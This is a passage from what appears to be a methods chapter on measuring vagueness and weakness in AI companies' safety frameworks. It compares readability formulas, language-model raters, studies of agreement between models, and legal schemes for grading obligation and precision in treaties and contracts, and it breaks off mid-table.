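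With this method, the safety-case pair goes from strong to weak and gains a qualifying phrase. The threshold pair has nothing to count, because it is a definition. The pause pair is strong in both versions, since "commit to" and "will" both bind the company. This result corrects the false improvement in the automatic count but does not capture the loss of the broader promise to pause. Zhu considered coding only the strength of the obligation but decided against it, because most material changes in the frameworks affected other things, such as a commitment's scope, who must act, or what happens when a model crosses a threshold.

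## Readability formulas and why they do not measure vagueness

Unlike hedge counts, which depend on the choice of word list, readability formulas use only the length of words and sentences. They ignore what the words mean, so their scores do not measure vagueness.

### The formulas

Accounting researchers mostly use the Fog index, which Robert Gunning developed:

Fog = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

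*Annual Report Readability, Current Earnings, and Earnings Persistence* (Li, 2006) gives the usual scale for the result, in years of schooling: 8 to 10 is childish, 12 to 14 ideal, 14 to 18 difficult, and 18 or more unreadable. Wall Street Journal editorials averaged 15.2. The median 10-K in Dyer and colleagues' sample scored 21.2, and half the reports scored between 20.5 and 22.0.

The two Flesch formulas count syllables instead of long words:

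Flesch Reading Ease = 206.835 − (1.015 × words per sentence) − (84.6 × syllables per word)

Flesch-Kincaid grade = (0.39 × words per sentence) + (11.8 × syllables per word) − 15.59

A higher Reading Ease score means easier text, and some laws set a minimum score for consumer documents. Higher Flesch-Kincaid and Fog scores mean harder text. Li got similar results from all three formulas, but warned that Microsoft Word's version of Flesch-Kincaid never reported a grade above 12, which made it useless for annual reports.

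### Fog scores for the three pairs

In the table, each quotation counts as one sentence and each hyphenated term as one word. The threshold pair again includes the words "AI progress".

| Pair | Words | Long words | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold pair | 9 to 7 | 2 to 3 | 12.5 to 19.9 |
| Safety-case pair | 11 to 9 | 3 to 4 | 15.3 to 21.4 |
| Pause pair | 12 to 9 | 1 to 2 | 8.1 to 12.5 |

The Fog score rises in all three pairs. Google's threshold goes from ideal to unreadable on the usual scale, but most of that rise comes from one long word, "historical", rather than from vagueness. If Google had written "past rates", which is just as vague, the score would have been 14.2. The small rise that remains comes from removing "e.g.", "2x" and "2020-2024", which shortens the sentence, so the two long words still in it make up a larger share.

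The pause pair behaves in the same way. Changing "acceptable levels" to "safe levels" brings the later score down to 8.0, about where it started, and readers could still disagree about which levels are safe. Formal English has many long words for vague ideas, so Fog may often rise when a commitment becomes vaguer. It also rises for other reasons, as this invented commitment shows:

- Before: "We will test each model for dangerous skills."
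- After: "We will test each model for dangerous skills whenever the computing power used to train it has quadrupled since the last test."

The first version has eight words, one of them long, and scores 8.2. The second has 22 words, four of them long, and scores 16.1. Fog rises by almost eight points here because the company has said when it will test, and by about seven and a half in the threshold pair, where Google removed a figure and a baseline. The scores don't show which company became more precise.

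A vague sentence can also score as easy to read. "We will never release a model that poses an unacceptable risk", an example of a vague promise in the first section, has a Fog score of 8.0, at the bottom of the "childish" range. Swapping "will" and "may" never changes a Fog or Flesch score, because both words have one syllable.

Researchers don't normally score single sentences. Li, for example, dropped any filing with fewer than 3,000 words left after cleaning. But the same problem appears in whole documents, on a smaller scale. Suppose a framework has 5,000 words in 200 sentences, and 22% of its words are long. Its Fog score is 18.8. If the developer adds the 14-word trigger above to twenty different commitments, the score rises to about 19.3. That increase is larger than the rise in annual reports over the 17 years to 2013, which was about 0.4 points based on Dyer and colleagues' estimate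 of the trend, after controls for company characteristics. Replacing "past" with "historical" once would add less than 0.01.

### How Fog became a sign of bad news

The index owes much of its popularity in accounting to Li (2008). The published version of *Annual report readability, current earnings, and earnings persistence* reported that companies with lower earnings wrote longer annual reports with higher Fog scores. Among profitable companies, those with more readable reports also had more persistent profits. Li attributed these patterns to managers making reports harder to read to hide bad news, either about the current year or about how long a good year would last.

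In the draft, which covers 55,719 reports filed between 1994 and 2004, the first effect was small. Reports from loss-making companies scored about 0.16 points higher than those from profitable ones, while the standard deviation across all reports was 1.4. Adding earnings to the other factors in the analysis barely improved its predictions of a report's score. The link with lasting profits was stronger. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of readability went with about as large a difference in the persistence of profits as the same move in accruals, the part of earnings not yet received or paid in cash, which accountants already watched closely.

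Even the stronger result doesn't show that anyone was hiding anything. Li concedes that deliberate obfuscation is difficult to separate from a simple association, and Bloomfield (2008), in *Discussion of "Annual report readability, current earnings, and earnings persistence"*, weighs several explanations of the results. A bad year may just take more explaining. In Li's data, Fog was also higher at companies with volatile businesses, large one-off charges or recent acquisitions, which are all complicated to describe.

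The same ambiguity would affect safety frameworks. A developer whose models have become more dangerous has to describe more kinds of risk and more elaborate safeguards, which could raise its framework's Fog score whether or not the developer is being evasive.

### Familiar long words and badly measured sentences

Loughran and McDonald criticized both halves of the formula in their 2014 paper on readability. They found that the count of long words in 10-Ks is dominated by common business words such as "company", "operations" and "management", which are unlikely to confuse anyone who reads annual reports. The share of long words also correlated with other readability measures in a way that contradicted its usual interpretation.

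Safety frameworks have their own familiar long words, including "capability", "deployment", "evaluation" and "security". Replacing "release" with "deployment" throughout a framework would raise its Fog score without making it harder for anyone in the field to read. A short technical term, such as "weights", does not count as a long word but may puzzle a newcomer.

Loughran and McDonald accept that sentence length is a reasonable sign of difficulty. They object to it because of the measurement problem described earlier, which may also explain why published scores differ. Li's median for 10-Ks was 19.2, two points below that of Dyer and colleagues. The different years covered by the two samples do not explain the gap, because the later study's trend of about 0.02 points a year is far too small. Much of the gap probably comes from how each program prepared the text and identified the ends of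 sentences. Fog scores from different studies are therefore not comparable, and a framework's score means little unless the same program has also scored the previous version.

### File size as a substitute

Loughran and McDonald proposed a much simpler measure, the size of the complete 10-K file on the SEC's website. Anyone can reproduce it, and it doesn't require splitting sentences or counting syllables. They define readability as how effectively a report communicates information relevant to the company's value, and readers must read through more to find that information in a larger file.

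Companies with larger files had more volatile share prices after filing, larger earnings surprises and more disagreement among analysts. These relationships held after controls for other company characteristics, and Loughran and McDonald argue that they don't just reflect how complex each company is. They concluded that the SEC, which had considered using Fog to find badly written documents, should worry less about style and encourage companies to write more concisely.

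The main objection is that a file contains much more than text. Bonsall, Leone and colleagues (2017), in *A plain English measure of financial reporting readability*, caution that a vast amount of the change in 10-K file sizes over time is unrelated to the wording. In the IBM filing that McDonald broke down, the report's text made up less than a tenth of the characters. A new business or accounting rule can also give a company good reason to write more, which makes the file larger even if each page is as clear as before.

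Loughran and McDonald later moved away from readability. *Textual Analysis in Finance* (2020) argues that the concept is misspecified and that researchers should try to measure the company's complexity instead, which they attempted in *Measuring Firm Complexity* (2023). Measuring complexity may suit investors, because a complicated company is harder to value, but it is of no use for judging a promise.

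They had also warned that file size would probably not work well for other types of document, such as press releases. It would work badly for frameworks, because the size of a PDF depends heavily on its images and fonts, and a new cover could outweigh every change to the text. Counting only the characters of text would solve that problem, but any cut would still count as an improvement in readability. The later wording of the threshold pair is nine characters shorter than the earlier wording, so it would count as slightly more readable, although it is much less readable by the Fog index. A framework would also count as more readable if its developer deleted half of its commitments.

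### Measuring plain English directly

Bonsall and colleagues tried to repair the measure of style rather than abandon it. They use the Bog index, a score from commercial editing software that looks for the faults plain-English guides warn against. These include passive verbs and "hidden verbs", as when a company writes "conduct an assessment of" instead of "assess". The index has three parts:

Bog = sentence Bog + word Bog − pep

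Sentence Bog is the square of the average sentence length, divided by 35. Word Bog is a penalty for style faults and difficult words, where difficulty depends on how familiar a word is rather than how many syllables it has. Pep is a credit for features that make writing livelier. A higher total means harder text.

Bog scores words by familiarity, which addresses the complaint about "company" and "management". Bonsall and colleagues also tested the index more directly than most researchers in this field test theirs, by running controlled experiments and checking how it responded to a regulation meant to make prospectuses more readable. These tests are good evidence that Bog measures readability, but not that it measures vagueness. Adding the testing trigger to the invented commitment makes it less vague, yet raises sentence Bog alone from 1.8 to 13.8.

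The Bog Index penalises passive verbs, which can also make a promise vague. They let the writer leave out who will act, and readers may then disagree about who has broken the promise. But the index would not register the difference between "will be updated" and "may be updated" in the safety-case pair, because both are passive.

### Separating information from obfuscation

A text can be difficult because of its subject or because of how it is written. Studies that use readability scores have struggled to separate the two, according to *The Fog Index in Accounting Research*, a review of the field. In 2018, Bushee, Gow and Taylor proposed a way to separate them using conference calls, on which managers present their results and analysts ask questions.

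Analysts have little reason to make a company's results sound obscure. If their questions are full of long words and sentences, the subject probably requires them. The researchers therefore used the analysts' Fog score on each call to predict the managers' score. They treated the predicted part as information and the remainder as obfuscation. For example, if the managers' predicted score is 15 and their actual score is 18, the other three points count as obfuscation.

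Signs that some investors knew more than others were weaker where the information part was larger and stronger where the obfuscation part was larger. An overall Fog score adds the two parts together, so a high score could come from either one.

Applying this method to a safety framework would require a similar text by someone with no reason to obscure the subject. A report by outside testers on the same risks might work, although it would contain findings rather than promises. Twelve developers are also too few to estimate the relationship well. Even then, the remainder would measure unnecessary difficulty rather than vagueness. The promise never to release a model that poses an "unacceptable risk" scores so low on Fog that it would show no obfuscation.

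### Where readability scores are still useful

Readability formulas are better suited to comparing many documents of the same kind, especially to check whether a plain-language rule has worked. Dyer and colleagues found that 10-Ks became more readable between 1998 and 2000, probably because of the SEC's plain-English rules, and then less readable in every later year they studied. Bonsall and Miller, in *Does Readability of Financial Disclosures Affect the Bond Market?*, link the improvement to better credit ratings, less disagreement between the rating agencies and lower borrowing costs. So even professional readers seem to benefit from clear writing.

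Aikawa and Yoshida found the opposite in Japan after the 2019 reform, even though the reform called for plain language. The average readability score of companies' risk sections fell from 7.95 to 7.77, and the decline occurred across the whole range of companies. The researchers used a formula designed for Japanese, which accounts for the share of words of Chinese origin. English formulas would be as unsuitable for Naver's Korean-language frameworks as for Japanese reports.

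A readability score can show whether employees and the public can probably follow a safety framework. It can also help explain why readers disagree about a commitment. Suppose two people read Anthropic's 2023 passage on techniques costing less than 1% of the total training cost and disagree about whether it covers a particular model. If the passage scores badly, a researcher can rewrite it in short sentences, keeping the 1% limit, and ask them again. If they now agree, they disagreed because the text was hard to read. Shorter sentences would not settle a disagreement about what counts as an "acceptable" level of risk.

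## Using language models as raters

Language models, unlike readability formulas, respond to the meaning of a text, so a researcher can ask a model directly whether a commitment has become vaguer.

Researchers use language models in four main ways. They ask a model to summarise a document, so that they can measure how much text it removes; to rate a whole document on a scale; to sort sentences or short passages into categories; or to compare two versions of the same passage. Comparing versions suits safety frameworks best, because the researcher has already matched each commitment with its later version. But the most detailed evidence on reliability comes from ratings of whole documents.

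### Measuring bloat with summaries

Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2023), in *Bloated Disclosures*, had ChatGPT summarise companies' disclosures without setting a length. The summaries were only about 25% to 30% as long as the originals. The researchers define bloat as the share of the text that disappears:

bloat = (length of original − length of summary) / length of original

A 10,000-word report with a 3,000-word summary therefore has a bloat of 70%.

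Kim and colleagues reported that the summaries explained share-price reactions better than the full documents. Companies with more bloated disclosures had lower price efficiency, meaning their share prices reflected information less well, and higher information asymmetry, meaning some investors knew more than others.

Nikolaev withdrew the latest version of the paper from a preprint server on 9 October 2025, and the researchers wrote in a notice that they are re-evaluating the data, methods and conclusions. The results may still be right, but until a new version appears, they aren't reliable evidence that bloat harms investors.

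Even if the results hold up, bloat does not measure vagueness. A summary could remove little from the invented commitment "We will test each model for dangerous skills", so its bloat would be low. A 22-word version that also says when the company will test is more precise, but if a summary cut it to those eight words, its bloat would be 64%. A promise never to release a model that poses an "unacceptable risk" is vague, but it is so short that its bloat would probably be close to zero.

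### How far seven models agreed

In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) tested how much a rating depends on the choice of model. They had seven models rate the same managers' answers to analysts' questions, taken from 1,946 earnings calls that S&P 500 companies held in 2024. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba. All seven received the same definitions, scales and instructions, and each returned a score, a confidence level and a short justification.

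For each of thirteen measures, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between every pair of models. This is 1 if two models put the calls in the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated. The average was only 0.52, and it varied widely between measures. The table's last two columns show how reliable the average of all seven models is, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Rank correlation between models | Variation due to the text | Reliability of average, for ranking | Reliability of average, for levels |
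|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.85 | 74.0% | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Uncertainty | 0.64 | 20.9% | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Specificity, as a general rating | 0.54 | 42.4% | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Management clarity | 0.53 | 25.5% | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Specificity ratio | 0.23 | 3.9% | 0.49 | 0.22 |

The specificity ratio had the lowest agreement of the thirteen measures, even though it was the only one with an explicit counting rule. The models were prompted to count details in much the same seven categories as the standard specificity score, then divide the count by the total number of words.

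The models made different errors in counting both details and words. The median number of details per call ranged from 12 for OpenAI's model to 100 for Google's. Their word totals ranged from about a tenth of the true number to more than twice it. According to its own output, DeepSeek's model estimated the total by dividing the number of characters by 4.5. When the researchers substituted the true word counts, the average correlation rose from 0.23 to 0.47. A researcher who wants a ratio should therefore use the model to list the details and an ordinary program to count the words.

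The models' confidence did not help identify the better scores. About 30% of scores had a confidence of exactly 0.80. When Boustanifar and Mansouri kept only the calls on which both models in a pair were relatively confident, the average correlation fell to 0.48.

Disagreement between models may be a poor measure of vagueness, even though vagueness shows up as disagreement between informed readers. In the study, when the models disagreed more about a call, analysts' later forecasts were not significantly further apart, and share trading after the call was not significantly different. Much of the disagreement seems to come from the models rather than from any ambiguity that human readers notice.

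### What averaging repairs

The researchers divided the variation in scores into three parts. On average, 34% came from differences between calls that the models agreed on (T in the formulas below). Another 33% arose because some models gave consistently higher scores than others (P), and the remaining 32% because models reacted differently to particular calls (R). Averaging seven models divides P and R by seven:

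reliability for ranking = T / (T + R/7)

reliability for levels = T / (T + P/7 + R/7)

For uncertainty, T is 20.9%, P is 62.3% and R is 16.9%. The reliability for ranking is 20.9 / (20.9 + 2.4), or 0.90, so the average ranks the calls reliably. This calculation omits P because a model that scores every call high does not change their order. Including P lowers the reliability for levels to 0.65, so a different set of seven models could give noticeably higher or lower scores.

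The average of the seven models' ratings reached a reliability of 0.80 for ranking on ten of the thirteen measures, but for levels on only five. By the same formula, averaging three models instead of seven would lower the ranking reliability for management clarity from 0.80 to 0.63.

The same models should rate every version of a safety framework. If one model rates version 2.0 of Google's framework and another rates version 3.0, the difference in their scores may come entirely from the change of model. A fixed cut-off, such as treating any commitment that scores above 0.7 as vague, is also unreliable unless the researcher has set it for those particular models.

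The seven models were small and inexpensive, and some were already old, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. The researchers therefore had newer models from OpenAI and Google, current in September 2026, rescore 250 of the calls. The correlation between the two companies' models rose from 0.37 to 0.61 for the specificity ratio, from 0.68 to 0.73 for management clarity, and from 0.91 to 0.92 for sentiment.

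The newer models were much better at counting, and their specificity ratios came closer to those of a conventional program. The smaller gain on management clarity matters more here, because the prompt for that measure covered vague and evasive language. These two models still disagreed about management clarity.

### Grading passages as boilerplate or substantive

A model can also sort individual passages, which avoids averaging over a whole document. Jaworski and Sutton had Google's Gemini 3 Flash grade passages about AI from 9,821 annual reports by UK-listed companies as boilerplate, moderate or substantive. A boilerplate passage could appear unchanged in any report. A moderate passage identifies a specific area, and a substantive one describes a specific mechanism and gives concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. Their example of a substantive passage is about a company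 that allocated £5 million to make three AI systems comply with the EU's AI Act by a stated date.

The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. Only 4.3% of the 2025 reports contained mainly substantive passages about it. Most of the others were moderate rather than boilerplate, so companies usually identified a risk but did not explain what they were doing about it.

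These figures depend on how the researchers defined the grades. Reports that mentioned an AI supplier did much better, with 64.5% graded substantive. Jaworski and Sutton point out that this is partly because a passage about a supplier normally names it, and naming a system was one way to earn the top grade. A safety framework could likewise raise its grade by naming its tests. The grades also don't measure obligation, so "We will run these three named tests before every release" and "We may run these three named tests before every release" would probably receive the same grade.

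The researchers compared the model's labels with a person's for 474 passages. The model found 97% of the passages that described AI as a risk, and it was right 82% of the time when it applied that label. It also found 97% of the passages about a company's own use of AI, but it was right only 57% of the time when it applied that label. It was wrong about all 40 passages that it labelled as describing harm AI had already caused.

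This check has two weaknesses. A single annotator produced the human labels and reconsidered those that differed from the model's, so the final labels were not independent of the model. Any mistake that both had made remained uncorrected. The reported agreement also covers only the labels, not the grades from boilerplate to substantive. The 4.3% figure is best treated as a rough estimate.

### How instructions change the result

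Gun's counts of economic shocks showed that a result can depend heavily on which sections and labels a researcher includes. It can also depend on how a definition is worded. Gun had another language model, called a judge, check records that the original models had extracted. The judge accepted 36% of them under a detailed definition, which excluded effects that a company described only as possible. Gun estimated that 45% were correct under the looser wording of the original prompt.

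Models may score the same text differently even when given an explicit instruction. Boustanifar and Mansouri told their models to score political risk as zero unless the text explicitly referred to it, and gave tariffs as an example of such a reference. On one call, managers at the retailer Best Buy discussed tariffs at some length. OpenAI's model quoted the discussion and scored the call 0.75, while Alibaba's model mentioned it in its justification but scored the call 0.00. The researchers attribute this to different implicit definitions of political risk, although Alibaba's model also seems to have misapplied the prompt.

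Rules for rejecting faulty answers can also distort a sample. Gun's original procedure rejected a whole response if any part failed a check, so only 77.6% of risk-factor sections had a usable response from all four of his set-ups. When he judged the part about current and past shocks separately, the figure was 98.6%. The sections he lost tended to be older and longer. In a study of frameworks, a rejected response is missing data, and recording it as "no change" would hide some changes.

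A study that covers several years also needs consistent definitions. *Chitchat with AI* (Hang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) scored companies' answers to a climate questionnaire from 2010 to 2020. Because the questions changed over time, the researchers wrote one master scoring guide for all eleven years. They used Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings, to check that this guide ranked companies much as the separate yearly guides did.

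Hang and colleagues also converted each score into a percentile for its year. A percentile shows how a company compares with others, but it would hide a change they all share. If every AI developer's framework became vaguer by the same amount in the same year, their percentiles would stay the same.

### A procedure for comparing commitments

These findings suggest the following procedure for each matched pair of commitments, including any definitions that the commitments depend on.

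1. **Write a fixed codebook.** Ask about vagueness and weakness separately. For example: "Which text makes it easier for informed readers to agree on whether a given act kept the commitment?" and "Which text requires more of the company?" Allow the answers "Text A", "Text B" and "no difference", and use the same wording for every developer and year.
2. **Hide which version is newer.** Remove dates and version numbers, and present the two texts in random order. Then repeat the question with the order reversed. Models can favour a text because of its position or length, as *Beyond the Surface* (2025) notes. If a model chooses Text A both times, it has chosen a position rather than a version, and its answer shouldn't count.
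3. **Require a quotation for each answer.** Have a program check that the quoted words appear in the text, ignoring differences in spacing, typography and capital letters. In a companion study that Gun describes, only 50.6% of models' quotations matched the source exactly, but 95.6% matched once the researchers ignored those differences. A match shows that the words are real, and a person still has to judge whether they support the answer.
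4. **Use several models from different developers, and run each one more than once.** In Gun's audits, two runs of the same judge gave the same verdict on at least 95% of records, while a judge from another developer agreed with the first on 86%. Repeating one model therefore makes the results look more reliable than they are.
5. **Have people code a sample.** They should do so before seeing the models' answers, and the sample should include pairs on which all the models agreed.

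It is important to check cases where models agree, because they can make the same mistake. Gun and a co-author gave two models and two human readers the same 100 altered quotations and asked whether each alteration had kept the original meaning. The models chose the same label for 86 quotations, but for six of these, both readers had agreed on a different label. A researcher who checked only the cases where the models disagreed would have missed all six.

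Results for the human-coded sample should be reported separately for commitments that changed and those that didn't. If 85 of 100 commitments are unchanged, a model that always answers "no difference" will be right 85% of the time but miss every revision.

The three test pairs are useful for trying out the questions before the main study. The table lists the answers a good rater should give, based on the earlier discussion of each pair.

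| Pair | Is the later version vaguer? | Is it weaker? |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold pair | Yes | Not clearly, from the quoted words alone |
| Safety-case pair | Hardly | Yes |
| Pause pair | Yes | Yes |

If a model rates the safety-case pair as much vaguer, it is probably confusing vagueness with weakness, and the codebook needs to explain the difference more clearly. The models also need to see the whole sentence, because the quoted words in the threshold pair leave out the loss of "can", which weakens the threshold. If the researcher uses these pairs as worked examples in the prompt, they can't also be used to test the models.

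A researcher could also test a model with artificial pairs, some identical and some in which only "will" has become "may". Gun ran a similar check, mixing 90 records with deliberate errors into the material for his two judges, and both rejected all 90. A model that fails such a test is unsuitable, but passing doesn't guarantee good answers on subtler revisions.

The procedure needs many responses but is manageable. With three models, five runs and both orders, comparing the 33 commitments in version 2.0 of Google's framework with the next version would take 990 responses if each commitment had a counterpart. The researcher can then report how many commitments most of the models rate as vaguer, clearer or unchanged, and how many the models disagree about. A person should read every pair that the models mark as changed or disagree about.

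### When a model rates its own developer's framework

Several of the models a researcher might use come from companies with their own frameworks. Claude, for instance, could be rating Anthropic's policy, and a reader would reasonably ask whether it favours the company that made it.

Most research on this problem concerns self-preference bias, which *Beyond the Surface* defines as a model's tendency to favour its own responses when it acts as a judge. *UDA* (2025) found that this bias ranged from −38% to +90% on one set of questions, so some models rated their own answers lower than other judges did. These results apply directly to a framework only if the developer used the rating model to help draft it.

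*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) comes closer to testing company loyalty by measuring how strongly models associated the names of AI companies with "good". The models favoured, by a large margin, the company linked to whatever identity the researchers had temporarily given them, even when that company was fictional. The study tested word associations rather than document ratings, but the result suggests that a prompt shouldn't say which company made the model.

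Removing the developer's name from the text seems a sensible precaution, but it may not always help. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) links authorship labels to bias in both directions. According to *UDA*, showing real names reduced self-preference in larger models and increased it in smaller ones. Terms such as "ASL-3" and "Preparedness Framework" also identify the developer. A researcher can replace them with neutral terms, but a model may still recognise a passage from its training data.

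Researchers can estimate the bias in their own results. Suppose Claude gives Anthropic's framework 4.0 out of 5 for clarity and the other models give it an average of 3.4. If Claude also scores other developers' frameworks 0.2 higher than the other models do, then 0.2 of the 0.6 gap reflects Claude's generally higher scores, and only the remaining 0.4 could be favouritism. With so few frameworks, that 0.4 could also be chance.

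Comparing two versions of the same framework reduces the problem, because a model biased towards Anthropic should rate both versions too favourably. The bias could remain if the model can identify the newer text and tends to rate its developer's latest decisions more highly, which is another reason to hide dates and version numbers.

The safest course is to exclude each model's ratings of its own developer's framework. The remaining ratings may come from competitors' models, which could be biased against the developer, so at least one model should come from a company with no framework in the study. Excluding ratings also means that different sets of models score different developers, so researchers can use the average scores to follow one developer's framework over time but not to rank developers.

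## Grading obligation and precision as lawyers do

Anyone who asks a person or a language model whether a commitment has become vaguer or weaker has to define both terms. International lawyers have the same problem with treaties, which also contain promises that a court may never interpret. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) splits the problem into parts that a reader can grade separately.

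### Obligation, precision and delegation

Their scheme has three dimensions. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds the parties. Precision is how clearly the rule defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is how much authority the parties have given to outsiders, such as a court, to interpret the rule and settle disputes about it.

| Dimension | Steps, from highest to lowest |
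|---|---|
| Obligation | Unconditional duty; duty with implicit conditions; duty with reservations or escape clauses; duty only to try; recommendation or guideline; explicit statement that the text is not binding |
| Precision | Narrow questions of interpretation only; substantial but limited questions; broad discretion; a general standard that means something only in a specific situation; impossible to tell whether conduct complies |
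| Delegation (disputes) | Court with broad powers; court with limited powers; binding arbitration; non-binding arbitration; mediation; organised bargaining; purely political bargaining |

The lowest step for precision is close to the definition of vagueness used for safety frameworks.

Governments can set obligation and precision separately. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was legally binding, but most of its commitments were in general language. Two years later the Montreal Protocol added detailed rules, so precision rose while obligation stayed high. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on security and cooperation in Europe, was fairly precise, but the governments made clear that it was not legally binding.

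Abbott and colleagues distinguish all three dimensions from how much a rule demands. In their example, a speed limit of 55 miles per hour is precise, but "drive slowly" might slow people down more if they normally drive at 50 and take "slowly" to mean 40.

The scheme helps less with assigning the grades. Abbott and colleagues concede that nobody can fully turn the dimensions into measurements. They also criticise an earlier researcher, John King Gamble, for using a four-point scale of "concreteness" without describing the four points. A grading sheet for frameworks therefore needs a description of every score.

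### "Shall", "will" and "should" in the Paris Agreement

Bodansky (2016) points out that not every provision of a legal instrument creates a legal obligation, even in a binding treaty such as the Paris Agreement on climate change. The same is true of safety frameworks under California's SB 53. A large developer must comply with its own framework, but a sentence saying that it "may" do something does not require it to do anything.

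In *The 2015 Paris Agreement*, Rajamani grades individual provisions by where they appear, whom they address, whether they set any standard of conduct, which verbs they use, how precise they are, and what oversight supports them. She was on the UN climate secretariat's drafting team at the Paris talks.

| Article | Wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 4(2) | "Each Party shall prepare, communicate and maintain" national climate plans | Duty on every country |
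| 4(3) | Each new plan "will represent a progression" | Strong expectation |
| 4(4) | Developed countries "should continue taking the lead" | Recommendation |
| 7(9) | "Each Party shall, as appropriate," plan for adaptation | Duty softened by a qualifier |
| 4(5) | "Support shall be provided" to developing countries | Mandatory wording, but nobody in particular has to act |
| 7(2) | Parties "recognize" that adaptation is a global challenge | No obligation |

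The difference between "shall" and "should" mattered to the negotiators of the Paris Agreement. The final draft of Article 4(4) said that developed countries "shall" set emission targets, which the United States could not accept. Reopening the text could have wrecked the deal, so after frantic negotiations the secretariat declared the word a typographical error and changed it to "should".

A "shall" can also bind a country to less than it seems. Under Article 4(2) of the Paris Agreement, countries must prepare plans and pursue measures aimed at achieving them, but they don't have to succeed. Lawyers call this an obligation of conduct rather than of result. "We will work to reduce the risk" and "We will reduce the risk" differ in the same way, but a count of strong verbs would score them the same.

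In the Paris Agreement, "will" is weaker than "shall", partly because the negotiators considered "shall" for Article 4(3) and rejected it. In Zhu's scale for safety frameworks, "will" ranks highest, alongside "must". This ranking also makes sense, because "we will" is an ordinary way for a company to make a promise. A researcher should therefore decide how to rank the verbs for the type of document being studied before grading any text.

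### Studies that grade many treaties

*Explaining Away the Human Rights Dummy* (Koremenos and Hong, 2012) uses a random sample of 234 international agreements, each graded for precision on a four-point scale. Overall, 30% were very precise and 2% very vague. Among human rights agreements, 39% were in the two vaguer grades, compared with 2% of economic agreements.

Koremenos and Hong suggest that human rights treaties can be vague because a country can still benefit when others interpret them less strictly, not necessarily because governments are insincere. If a treaty bans child labour without defining a child, one country might apply the ban to everyone under 18 and another only to those under 15. The first may wish the second did more, but it is still better off than with no treaty. If an arms treaty said only "reduce ballistic weapons", however, the country that cut more could end up worse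 off than with no treaty. When the researchers controlled for differences of this kind and for the number of parties, the link between human rights and imprecision essentially disappeared.

Competing AI developers are closer to the second case. A developer that interprets "acceptable" risk strictly could fall behind one that interprets it loosely, so vague promises give each developer less reason to trust the others to show restraint.

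A single grade for a whole agreement cannot show which promise changed. *Do Human Rights Treaty Obligations Matter?* (Mulesky and Sandholtz, 2019) uses grades for the strength and precision of every provision in ten global human rights treaties. For a later version of the data, two people coded each treaty independently, and the lead researcher settled their differences. A study should report how often the coders agreed before their differences were settled.

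Later work with these data found that states were less likely to ratify treaties with more "demanding" obligations, a term *Reserving Rights* (Zvobgo, Sandholtz and Mulesky, 2020) uses for provisions that are strong and precise and require domestic action. This is some evidence that the grades measure something governments care about. But a combined label would be a poor choice for tracking revisions, because it would not show whether a provision that lost the label had become weaker or vaguer.

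Evidence on whether such wording changes behaviour is mixed. *Soft law in the Paris Climate Agreement* describes studies comparing compliance with binding and non-binding obligations as equivocal. James Morrow's study of prisoner-of-war agreements, which Koremenos and Hong quote, found that the clarity of the law mattered when at least one side had not ratified the treaty but made no discernible difference when both had. If company promises work the same way, precise wording matters most where no law makes the promise binding.

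### Why people sign vague contracts

Lawyers distinguish between rules, such as "do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour", and standards, such as "do not drive recklessly". With a rule, the lawmaker decides in advance what is unacceptable, while a standard leaves that decision to a court, which makes it afterwards, once it knows the facts.

Drafters often combine precise rules with general ones. The Treaty of Rome, which founded the European Economic Community, banned agreements between companies to fix prices. Its drafters could not foresee every harmful agreement, so they also banned any that distorted competition and left the European Court to work out which ones did.

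Business contracts contain standards too. A distributor might promise to use its "best efforts" to sell a product without agreeing to a sales target. Contracts to buy a company almost always include a "material adverse change" clause, which lets the buyer withdraw if something serious and unexpected happens before the deal closes. In 2018 Delaware's Court of Chancery found that such a change had occurred at the drug company Akorn and released the buyer, Fresenius Kabi, from the deal.

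Choi and Triantis (2010), in *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design*, argue that vague terms can be a sensible choice, even though they cause expensive lawsuits and many people advise companies to replace them with precise ones. Scott and Triantis (2005), in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, explain one reason. A precise term costs more to draft because the parties have to think through what might go wrong. A vague term postpones much of that cost until there is a dispute, which may never happen. The parties can also make a possible lawsuit cheaper or more useful by agreeing in advance who will have to prove what.

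### When the company interprets its own promise

This argument depends on someone other than the promisor interpreting the term. A buyer and a seller both agree to a contract, each has a reason to hold the other to it, and a court can settle their disputes. The developer of a safety framework chooses the words, decides what they mean in practice and can replace them later. Abbott and colleagues describe a similar weakness in international law. Where courts are weak, the governments bound by a vague norm usually interpret it themselves, and no legislature can overturn a self-serving reading.

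A vague term in a framework therefore leaves the decision to the company rather than to a judge who will know more, and the company may be deciding at the moment when it most wants to release a model. SB 53 changes this only partly. It provides for civil penalties, so a court might eventually have to decide what a developer's framework requires, but until then outsiders can only guess how the court would interpret a word such as "acceptable".

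One reason for using vague terms does carry over, because AI developers cannot foresee every danger and a fixed number can go out of date. But a developer can add a standard to a fixed rule instead of replacing the rule with one. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy tied comprehensive assessments to either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements. It also let the Responsible Scaling Officer decide that an assessment was warranted. That discretion could only add assessments, so it covered unforeseen cases without loosening the rule.

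Another solution is to let an outsider interpret the vague term. In research that Koremenos and Hong cite, less precise agreements were more likely to give an international body authority to settle disputes. If AI developers use vague terms for the same reasons as people who draft contracts, the vaguer commitments in their frameworks should more often name an outside reviewer with the power to decide what the terms mean. If those commitments leave the decision to the company, the contract-law defence of vagueness does not apply.

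### A grading sheet for commitments

The sheet below has six scores for each commitment. The first four measure precision, and the last two measure how firmly the commitment binds the developer. The levels for strength come from Zhu's codebook.

| Component | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Named person or body | The company ("we") | Passive verb or unnamed body | Impossible to tell |
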